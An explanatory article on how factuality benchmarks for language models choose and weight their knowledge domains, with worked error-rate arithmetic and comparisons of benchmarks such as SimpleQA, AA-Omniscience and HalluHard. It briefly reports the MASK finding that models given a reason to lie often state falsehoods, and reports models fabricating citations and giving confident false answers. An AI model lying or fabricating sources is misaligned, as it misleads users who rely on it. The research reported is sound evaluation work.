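# Choosing Which Knowledge Domains a Factuality Evaluation Must Cover

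## What does a factuality evaluation measure, and why does the choice of domains matter?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns many facts and some errors, and its knowledge still has many gaps. When someone asks it about a court case or the dose of a drug, it may answer correctly, answer wrongly in the same confident tone, or respond "I don't know." A factuality evaluation measures how often each of these happens. The evaluator asks the model questions with known answers, often several thousand of them, and counts each type of response.

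Factuality evaluations differ in the subjects they cover. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a test from the AI company OpenAI whose most common subjects are science and technology, politics and art. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose fields such as law, health and business instead. A model may know a lot about television and little about tax law, so its overall score depends partly on which subjects the evaluator chose.

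### Factuality, honesty and faithfulness

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe factuality as the absolute correctness of generated text with respect to established verification sources. Because this standard is external to the model, an evaluator needs the question, the answer and a reliable source, but does not need to know what the model learned from or how it works. Bang and colleagues concede that an external standard can be difficult to define and is sometimes controversial. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting only questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time.

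Factuality is easy to confuse with truthfulness because "truthful" has two senses. We call a witness truthful if she doesn't say anything she believes is false, even if she is mistaken. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) separates the two senses: an AI system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states what it believes. Factuality corresponds to truthfulness in the paper's sense.

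Measuring honesty takes a different experiment. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a model a reason to lie about a fact and record what it states. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, and compare the earlier statement with that belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the known answer. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A high factuality score is therefore poor evidence that a model is honest, and a wrong answer in a factuality test is poor evidence that it lied. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Factuality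 can be measured without that insight, by comparing the model's answers with known facts.

Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary saying that the regulator rejected it. The summary is unfaithful to the article, and because the article is right, it is also factually wrong. But an unfaithful answer can be factually correct. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that has to answer from this document is unfaithful if it replies "Paris", even though the Games were held there.

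A model can be good at sticking to supplied documents and weak at answering from memory, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70% with documents and 31% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36% with documents and 57% from memory. An evaluator therefore can't measure how much a model knows about medicine by giving it medical articles to summarize.

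A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall without search, tools or supplied documents. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge still matters for models that can search the web because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to recognize a field's acronyms before it can look anything up efficiently.

OpenAI uses "hallucination" for any plausible but false statement that a model makes with confidence, while Bang and colleagues reserve it for text that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input. For example, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, it might answer Tokyo. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, this is not a hallucination because it matches the training data, but a factuality evaluation still counts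 it as wrong.

### From one question to an error rate

One AA-Omniscience question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The model gets no documents or tools. Jackson and colleagues tell it which field the question comes from, ask for only the answer, and say that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

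The reply then goes to a grader, a language model that sees the question, the reference answer and the reply. It marks "24.8" as correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model abstains, for example by replying that it is not certain of the value without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted. These three grades come from SimpleQA. Jackson and colleagues added a fourth, partially correct, for replies such as "25" that are accurate but not detailed enough.

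Most replies are easy to grade, but hedged ones are not, and tests differ in how they grade them. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, to which the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect. Jackson and colleagues instead instruct their grader to mark a reply as not attempted if it disclaims knowledge and then offers two possible names, one of them right. A model that tends to offer several possible answers could score worse under the first rule than under the second.

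Graders seem to make few mistakes on short answers. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. The reference answers are a bigger concern. After a third person answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, reputable sources disagreed, or more than one answer was right. So even a model that knew everything would probably show a small error rate.

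The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the same total. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partially correct replies. The table shows invented results for three imaginary models answering the same ten questions.

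| Model (invented) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20% | 30% | 38% |

A and B have the same accuracy, even though A guesses when it lacks the answer and B mostly abstains. A and C both give false answers to three questions in ten, but C's hallucination rate is half of A's because C lacks the answer to many more questions and abstains on most of them. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, while the error rate describes how often users receive a false answer across all the questions they ask.

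A simple identity connects the three:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

For model A this gives 0.4 × 75%, or 30%. The identity is useful because evaluators often publish accuracy and the hallucination rate but not the error rate. For example, Jackson and colleagues reported in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Their error rates were therefore about 39% and 49%.

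The gaps between real models can be as wide as those in the table. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it abstained on only 1% of questions and got 75% wrong. The newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. OpenAI calls these error rates the "rate of hallucination". Under AA-Omniscience's formula, the rates would be 99% and 33%, so hallucination rates from different publications can't be compared without checking the denominator.

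Newer models have changed the figures a good deal, but comparing models still requires more than one measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test from autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (accuracy minus error rate), with 54 points against 46 for Fable 5.1. Subtracting net score from accuracy gives an error rate of about 22% for Fable 5.1 and only about 5% for Carbon, although Carbon answered fewer questions correctly.

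### Domains and their weights

A domain is a body of knowledge that an evaluator treats as one unit, with its own questions and error rate. The evaluator has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins, because the knowledge itself doesn't determine it. For example, AA-Omniscience has separate domains for health and law, and a question about who may prescribe a controlled drug could reasonably go into either.

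Assigning questions that span two domains to one or the other changes the error rate reported for each. Suppose a model gets 4 of 80 general health questions wrong, 16 of 80 general law questions wrong, and 10 of 20 drug-law questions wrong. If the drug-law questions count as health, the model's error rate is 14% in health and 20% in law. If they count as law, the rates are 5% and 26%. Readers given the second pair of rates would think the model nearly three times as reliable on health as readers given the first, even though both pairs come from the same 180 answers.

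To get from domain results to one overall figure, the evaluator gives each domain a weight, which is its share of the overall score:

overall error rate = Σ (domain weight × domain error rate)

The sum runs over all the domains, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions wrong in one domain and 30% in another (the numbers are again invented). If the evaluator mixes the domains 80 to 20, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If the mix is 20 to 80, the same answers give an overall error rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. Each percentage point of weight moved from the easier domain to the harder one adds a quarter of a percentage point to the overall rate. When two models have different strengths, changing the weights can reverse their ranking.

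An evaluator who pools all the answers into one percentage weights each domain by its number of questions, whether or not they mean to. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues used a model to sort the questions by topic only after people had written them. Of the 4,326 questions, 858 concerned science and technology, so that topic makes up about 20% of the score, although no one fixed that share in advance. A domain that the evaluator leaves out has a weight of zero, so choosing which domains to cover is the coarsest part of choosing the weights.

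The formula works for error rates because the evaluator controls the denominator, the number of questions. It does not work for the hallucination rate, where the denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in each of two domains. In the first it gets 90 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2, a hallucination rate of 80%. In the second it gets 40 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 48, a rate of 20%. The two rates average 50%, but the rate over all 200 questions is 29%, because the model gave wrong answers to 20 of the 70 questions it failed to answer correctly. The domain where the model knows less has more weight in this overall rate, and how much more varies from model to model. The error rates, 8% and 12%, average 10%, which is also the error rate over all 200 questions.

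An overall error rate of 10% can support two claims. The narrower one is that the model gets about 10% of questions wrong when they resemble the test questions and come from the same domains in the same proportions. This follows if the questions are sound, the grading is accurate and there are enough questions to limit the effect of chance. The broader claim, which is usually what readers care about, is that the model gets about 10% of factual questions wrong in general, including in domains the test did not cover.

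Suppose a model has a 10% error rate in the tested domains, and those domains make up half of the target knowledge, meaning all the knowledge the score is meant to represent. The test result is compatible with a true overall error rate of 7.5%, if the rate in the untested half is 5%, or of 25%, if that rate is 40%. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that their sorting of models into more and less reliable ones may not hold for other question sets. An evaluator who wants to claim that a score holds for all the target knowledge has to support that claim separately, either by showing that the chosen domains represent the target knowledge or by giving evidence that error rates in some domains predict those in others.

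## How have evaluators chosen their domains?

Most evaluators have chosen domains for practical reasons, and few began by defining the knowledge they wanted to test and then picking domains to represent it. They picked subjects with facts that are easy to check, subjects where they expected models to fail, or a list that looked broad. Some left the choice to their question writers. More recently, evaluators have cited a field's economic importance or the questions people actually ask. Anyone reading a score needs to know the reason for the choice, because it affects which kinds of knowledge a benchmark (a fixed set of questions used to compare models) includes and omits.

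### Ease of checking

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested only biographies because they suit its scoring method. Long answers mix true and false statements, so the method splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. This works only if people can agree on whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies mostly meet the first condition because they consist largely of dates, places, jobs and works. Much of a model's account of why a government fell, by contrast, would be a matter of interpretation. Wikipedia also covers people fairly well and is reasonably consistent.

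FActScore sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and asked each model to write their biographies. Freelance annotators checked the facts against the English Wikipedia for about $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The choice of people mattered more than the choice of model. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for people who appear often in training text to 16% for the rarest.

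The method favours people notable enough to have a Wikipedia page, and it can treat a gap in Wikipedia as a mistake by the model. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were errors that an annotator could find only by reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if it were true. One was the statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which may well be true but counted against the model because the article didn't mention it.

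*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats the argument for using biographies and reuses the same 183 people. Its scores therefore still cover only one domain, biographies, which Min and colleagues chose because they could check them.

### Expected failure

Language models learn from human writing, which contains many false claims. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions that models would answer falsely as a result. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model is likely to give it because of its training text. For example, the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, replied that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

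Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 TruthfulQA questions themselves. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly. They tried these on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, and kept these without testing them. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law, finance, politics, conspiracies, fiction, proverbs, and myths and fairytales.

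The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family on these questions, which had popular misconceptions behind them, but better on questions with the same sentence structure and no such misconception. The choice of questions therefore affected whether larger models did better or worse, as well as how high the scores were, and an evaluator who used only one set would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

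TruthfulQA covers a subject to the extent that people hold false beliefs about it. Its law questions include which relatives Californians may not marry and what anyone in the US may legally carry, so an evaluator learns little from them about a model's knowledge of contract or tax law. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions test for a weakness rather than performance on a useful task. They report results by category, and the best model was less truthful than the human participant in almost every category. But the average category has only 21 or 22 questions, so a single answer changes its score by nearly five percentage points.

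Lin and colleagues also tried early on to take harm into account. They suspected that false answers about health or law are more likely to deceive people than false answers about proverbs. The models still did poorly when they looked only at the categories with a real risk of deception.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Saturation is a particular risk for a test that targets one model's failures, because the test loses its value as developers correct those failures.

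### A list meant to be broad

LongFact, a 2024 set of open-ended prompts that Wei and colleagues cite as related work, covers 38 topics. A long list of topics avoids the narrowness of a test made up of biographies, but its length doesn't show which subjects are missing, and the person who writes the list may not notice the gaps.

In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) documented how they chose the domains for MACE, a set of 12,000 questions from February 2026. They built MACE to study how confident models are when a question has several right answers. They wanted domains that differ from one another, have answers anyone can verify and offer thousands of possible questions. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for candidates over several rounds, then tried to write at least 200 questions with verified answers for each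 candidate. They settled on six domains: award winners, holders of political office, the regions of countries, mathematical concepts, rivers, and languages.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks in asking GPT-4o to suggest domains. It tended to suggest ones that sounded factual, such as "influential scientists", without checking whether the answers were objective. It leaned towards subjects with plenty of coverage in its training text, such as Western awards, and could underrepresent less documented cultures and disciplines. It also sometimes invented reasons why a domain was unsuitable. Human review can catch the first and third problems, because reviewers can see the faulty output. It helps less with the second, since a domain that GPT-4o never mentions gets reviewed only if a researcher thinks of it.

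The later steps favoured well-documented subjects even more. Wang and colleagues ranked Wikidata entries by views of their Wikipedia pages and kept up to 5,000 per domain, all with more than 1,000 views in a year. They also kept only entries whose records looked complete, such as awards with one winner a year and no gaps. After a final manual check, 175 of 8,422 awards (about 2%) remained. These filters were reasonable, because a model would otherwise lose the point for correctly naming a winner missing from the database, and questions about very obscure awards would show little except that no model knows the answer.

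MACE's domains are narrower than their names suggest, because every question follows a template. The river questions ask for a country through which one of several named rivers flows, and the mathematics questions ask for a number of a given type, such as a prime, between two limits. Each domain has 2,000 questions, so Wang and colleagues give river geography and mathematics equal weight when they average over domains. The templates suit their purpose because they keep difficulty roughly constant while the number of right answers changes, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about how much mathematics a model knows.

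### What question writers happened to like

OpenAI's SimpleQA had no list of domains. Wei and colleagues gave their question writers rules that did not concern the subject. Each question needed one lasting answer, supported by a web page, and had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The writers also looked at four answers from OpenAI models and had to drop the question unless at least one was wrong.

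The writers seem to have chosen topics they enjoyed and could easily look up. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Fandom, a collection of fan-written sites about shows, games and films, was next with 410. British university sites were a source for 154. The writers also liked questions with dates for answers, which make up about a third of the total.

Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about the founding of different Colombian municipalities, which gave that topic a weight of 2.7%. They suspect that many such clusters came from individual writers, though OpenAI published nothing that would identify who wrote each question. An evaluator probably would not have given Colombian municipalities that much weight on purpose.

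Haas and colleagues at Google made SimpleQA Verified to repair the test, keeping 1,000 of the original questions. The table lists the filtering steps in order, and its last column shows the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted.

| Step | Questions left | Removed in this step | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score |
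|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | – | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 28.5% | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 2,871 | 7.2% | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 | 7.2% | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' crawling preferences | 1,855 | 30.4% | 55.0 |
| Rebalance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 34.3% | 54.0 |
| Remove non-numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 8.3% | 56.1 |
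| Remove numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 3.9% | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 0% | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 6.8% | 55.6 |

The first three steps deal with repetition, and the fourth deals with publishers' restrictions on AI companies. Many web publishers use a file called robots.txt to tell these companies which pages they may not collect, for example for training models. Haas and colleagues removed every question that relied on a page from a publisher with such restrictions against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of the question's quality. This removed 809 questions. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts that may appear on only a handful of sites, so they could not always have found another source. Topics that depend heavily on restricted sites would lose the most questions. A publisher's decision about crawling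 can therefore affect how well a factuality evaluation covers a subject, regardless of whether people need to know about it.

In the fifth step, Haas and colleagues cut another 637 questions, mainly to balance the types of answer and secondarily the topics. They worried that a model with a specific weakness in handling dates would score too low on a test in which a third of the answers are dates. They also thought that too many of the questions were about science and technology.

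Haas and colleagues wanted questions on topics that users might ask about, but they balanced SimpleQA's existing topics against one another, not against data on what users ask. The more even shares are therefore not necessarily more representative. Because they had to work with the original writers' questions, they could reduce the share of overrepresented topics but couldn't add topics that nobody had written about.

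Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same at the end as at the beginning, although more than three quarters of the questions had been removed. This doesn't show that the mix of questions hardly matters, because other changes also affected the score. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, which tends to lower scores. Correcting faulty questions and accepting a range of numerical answers raised the score, which had reached 58.4 by that point. In the last step, they deliberately made the test harder again by removing questions that all three models got right.

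### Economic importance

AA-Omniscience starts from a list of fields. Jackson and colleagues chose six domains, which they divided into 42 topics: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. They gave three reasons for their choice. The six domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024 and cover 11 of the 20 highest-earning fields. People in these domains use language models heavily and increasingly. Their work also depends on getting facts exactly right, unlike purely physical or repetitive work.

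The wage figure is a more explicit justification than most benchmarks offer, and readers can check it, but it is only a rough guide to what a factuality evaluation should ask. Wages measure the value of all the work in a field, and much of that work doesn't involve recalling facts. A surgeon's pay, for example, reflects manual skill as well as knowledge of anatomy. The total for six domains also doesn't determine how many questions each of the 42 topics should get. Finally, wages don't account for the facts people need for unpaid activities, such as voting or looking after a sick parent.

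Jackson and colleagues built an automated agent to write the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. One health question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the true pelvis in adult males. The agent also revises or discards questions that are ambiguous or depend too much on a particular document. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues then used models from many AI companies to make sure that the remaining questions were difficult enough.

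This process favours the parts of a profession that people publish in precise form, such as case names, version numbers and measured quantities. A nurse's sense of when a patient is deteriorating is also health knowledge, but it would be hard to turn into a question with a short, exact answer. However, automated writing means that adding domains takes little effort, so the present list of six can change.

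Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, keeps the six domains and 42 topics but halves the number of questions to 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, as well as the 600 it had published with the first version, then added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on this version, with 54 points. Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 between Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, with 48 points. Opus 5.5's accuracy is 66%, two percentage points below Fable 5.1's. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, followed by Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

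The best net score on the first version of the test, a year earlier, was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the difference between 4.8 and 54 probably understates how much the best models have improved.

Version 1.1 also comes with a new set of public questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions and found that their net scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average, so the public questions give outsiders a good idea of what the test contains. The choice of domains affects even people who never look at AA-Omniscience, because the test makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models (10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate).

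### What users ask

Evaluators can also base their domains on what users ask. For *OmniBench*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Ant Group analysed 60,000 real user questions before building their benchmark. They sorted the questions by subject into 16 domains, such as digital technology or arts and entertainment, with 86 sub-domains. They also sorted them by purpose, such as looking up a fact, understanding an idea or asking for a plan.

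OmniBench itself is much smaller, with 1,267 items in Chinese. About 1,000 are open-ended questions that people asked on popular websites and apps, such as the search engine Baidu, the social network Rednote and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Language models wrote the remaining fifth from news reports, government documents and reference articles, to cover current affairs and questions that require several steps, although Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a collection of authentic user questions.

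Wang and colleagues filtered the real questions, removing requests for computer code and creative writing, questions that posed security risks and questions without a clear subject. Three language models then assigned each remaining question to a sub-domain, and the team excluded any question that no two models put in the same one. This probably removed some questions that span two fields, such as one about the tax treatment of a medical device.

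OmniBench scores seven aspects of an answer, one of which is factuality. For the open-ended questions, several models with search access draft reference answers, and another model merges them, keeping the points they agree on. The merged answer becomes a grading checklist, which people review. For some types of question, the graders also check the product's statements against web searches. With extended reasoning and web search switched on, the seven products that Wang and colleagues tested all scored between 67 and 74 out of 100 on factuality. Wang and colleagues break down the main results by product, aspect and type of question, but not by domain, so readers can't tell in which of OmniBench's 16 domains the products make the most mistakes.

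Google says user interest also drove the questions in FACTS Parametric, its test of parametric knowledge. The test has 2,104 questions, which the company describes as "trivia style". One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that the suite's overall score is the average of a model's accuracy on this test and three others.

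Cheng and colleagues collected questions that had interested many users. They picked the least frequent topics from this collection because popular topics tend to be easy for models. They then used language models to find questions with a single short answer that would not change. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered these questions using a search engine, and Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. Next, they put the questions to five freely downloadable models without search and kept only those that all five got wrong. Finally, three people checked each remaining question and answer, and discarded the question if they couldn't find a Wikipedia page to confirm the answer.

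Cheng and colleagues present the resulting mix of topics, which includes politics, sports and technology, as a picture of difficult questions in real traffic, though it represents at best a small part of that traffic. They started from questions that interest users, but their filters strongly influenced the final selection. The preference for rare topics conflicts with the aim of matching what people ask most. The Wikipedia rule excludes questions about, for example, a local bus timetable or the side effects of a new drug that Wikipedia hasn't covered yet. The difficulty filter leaves fewer questions on the topics that the five models answered best.

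Cheng and colleagues chose subjects differently for the other FACTS tests. In the search test, human writers produced 328 of the 1,884 questions, and the team generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. Many of the generated questions combine simple queries, such as which films an actor appeared in and when each came out. The subjects are therefore ones these two sources cover well.

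The test of faithfulness to documents covers finance, technology, retail, medicine and law because it is meant to reflect business use. Its writers had to avoid requests that call for expert knowledge, so its "medical" entry does not test medical knowledge, though an evaluator comparing benchmarks' domain lists could easily assume it does.

### The benchmarks compared

Whatever reason the developers gave, most of these benchmarks also depended on what people could easily check, often in Wikipedia. FActScore and FACTS Parametric require a Wikipedia page. MACE's developers made sure that Wikipedia could confirm the answers in every domain. SimpleQA didn't require Wikipedia, but its writers relied on it for four questions in five. A subject that Wikipedia covers badly had little chance of getting into any of these four benchmarks. AA-Omniscience avoids this limit by using professional and official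 sources, though it still needs facts that someone has published in an exact form.

| Benchmark | Domains | Main reason for the choice | Results by domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (2021) | 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies | Popular misconceptions that models were likely to repeat | Yes |
| FActScore (2023) | Biographies only | Facts that are easy to check | Not applicable, but yes by how rare the person is |
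| SimpleQA (2024) | No list in advance; science and technology, politics and art were the most common | Left to the question writers | No |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | SimpleQA's topics in more even proportions | Balance and data quality | Headline score covers all topics; each question has a topic label |
| FACTS Parametric (2025) | No fixed list; includes politics, sports and technology | User interest, then rarity, Wikipedia support and difficulty | No |
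| MACE (2026) | Awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers, languages | Variety among subjects with verifiable answers | Yes, in an appendix |
| OmniBench (2026) | 16 domains with 86 sub-domains | Subjects of real user questions | No; by product, aspect and question type |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (2026) | 6 domains with 42 topics | Wages, use of language models and need for precision | Yes |

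## How much do error rates differ between academic and professional domains?

When researchers give the same models the same task in several domains, the gap in error rates between the best and worst domains can exceed 20 percentage points. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task and on what the researchers count as an error. In some experiments, the order of the domains changes or the gap nearly disappears.

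Researchers usually measure these error rates by asking models for references, or for long answers backed by references, and counting the faulty citations or claims. Most of the rates below are therefore shares of citations or claims, unlike error rates on SimpleQA, which are shares of short questions asked.

### References in four disciplines

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for important papers on 101 topics, such as fatigue in welded steel connections or CRISPR gene editing. The topics came from four disciplines, and the requests used the same wording in each apart from the topic. The models produced 69,557 citations. A program searched for each one in three scholarly databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title and partly on the authors and year. Naser counted citations that scored at least 80 as real and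 the rest as fabricated.

On this count, the models fabricated 26.6% of their citations in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser compares the influence of domain, model and prompt using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.236 for the model, 0.193 for the domain, and 0.115 for whether the prompt asked for recent or foundational papers. The domain therefore mattered nearly as much as the model, even though the models' fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). Naser left out the largest models, so the comparison applies only to small and mid-sized ones.

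Naser reports fabrication rates of 74.1% for prompts asking for recent papers and 55.0% for prompts asking for foundational ones. The overall rate should therefore be at least 55%, but it is 41.7% across all 69,557 citations. The likely reason is an extra condition, in which Naser gave the models a list of real papers and asked them to pick five. Nearly all of those citations should be real. If the rates by domain and by model include them and the rates by prompt do not, the models fabricated citations from memory more often than the domain rates suggest. The V of 0.115 also looks too low, because a 19-point gap between two groups of similar size would give about 0.20. The wording of the prompt may have mattered as much as the domain.

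A more serious problem is that Naser counts a real paper as fabricated if none of the databases lists it or if the model garbled its title. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 of them as real. It also classified 8 of 75 lower-scoring citations as real. Citations scoring between 65 and 79 make up 58% of everything Naser counted as fabricated, so moving the threshold from 80 to 65 cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, which is probably closer to the truth.

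Naser recalculated the rates at this looser threshold for each model but not for each domain. Among the models, GPT-5-nano fell from second place to fifth, and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last. The order of the domains could change too, particularly if the databases cover engineering journals less well than AI papers. If the rates in all four domains fell by the same proportion, the gap between the best and the worst would shrink from 23.5 points to about 10. The audit is good evidence that fabrication rates differ between disciplines, but much weaker evidence of how much they differ.

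### Law, medicine, research and code

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) set models a harder task in *HalluHard*. They wrote or collected open-ended questions about law, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming, added two follow-up questions to each, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model then looked up and read the sources, and marked a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it.

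Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checked them for packages and functions that don't exist and marked the whole response as a hallucination if it found even one. The programming rates are therefore shares of responses and aren't comparable with the rates in the table's other three columns. The table shows some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming (per response) |
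|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

Without web search, every model had a lower error rate in law than in medicine or research. Across the 15 configurations without search, the average was 55% for law and 88% for each of the other two. With web search, the gap between law and medicine narrowed from about 40 points to 13 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished, and law became slightly the worst of the three domains. A ranking of domains for a model that answers from memory may therefore not hold when the same model can search the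 web.

Some of the gap between law and research may reflect how obscure the questions are rather than their domain. Many of the legal questions resemble bar exam questions, while half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

Fan and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 350 short questions in arts, geography, history, research and science, and found no clear dependence on domain. The kind of item did matter. The models gave more false answers about real but little-known artworks and papers than about invented ones, where they abstained more often. However, each category had only 50 questions, so a model's error rate in any category is uncertain by up to 14 points either way. An experiment of this size could rule out the very large gaps in the table but could easily miss a gap of ten points.

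Models also did well on law in another task. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, some with a citation attached. With an invented citation added to a true claim about general knowledge, the share of wrong responses reached 78% in the worst case. The same change had little effect on legal claims, where the models made few mistakes to begin with. However, the models only had to respond to claims they were given, and a model can do that well and still invent a case when a lawyer asks for one.

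### From engineering to the humanities

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, covered a wider range of scholarship. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts split equally among five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. They asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph about a concept and then supply references for it. One automated tool compared each paragraph's claims with a survey article on the concept. For eight of the models, a second tool, VeriScore, compared the claims with web search results. A third measure checked whether the references existed.

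Life sciences ranked first on VeriScore and arts and humanities last, but arts and humanities did best on references. Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences in factual support, because the fields differ in what counts as a scientific fact and in the quality of the available evidence.

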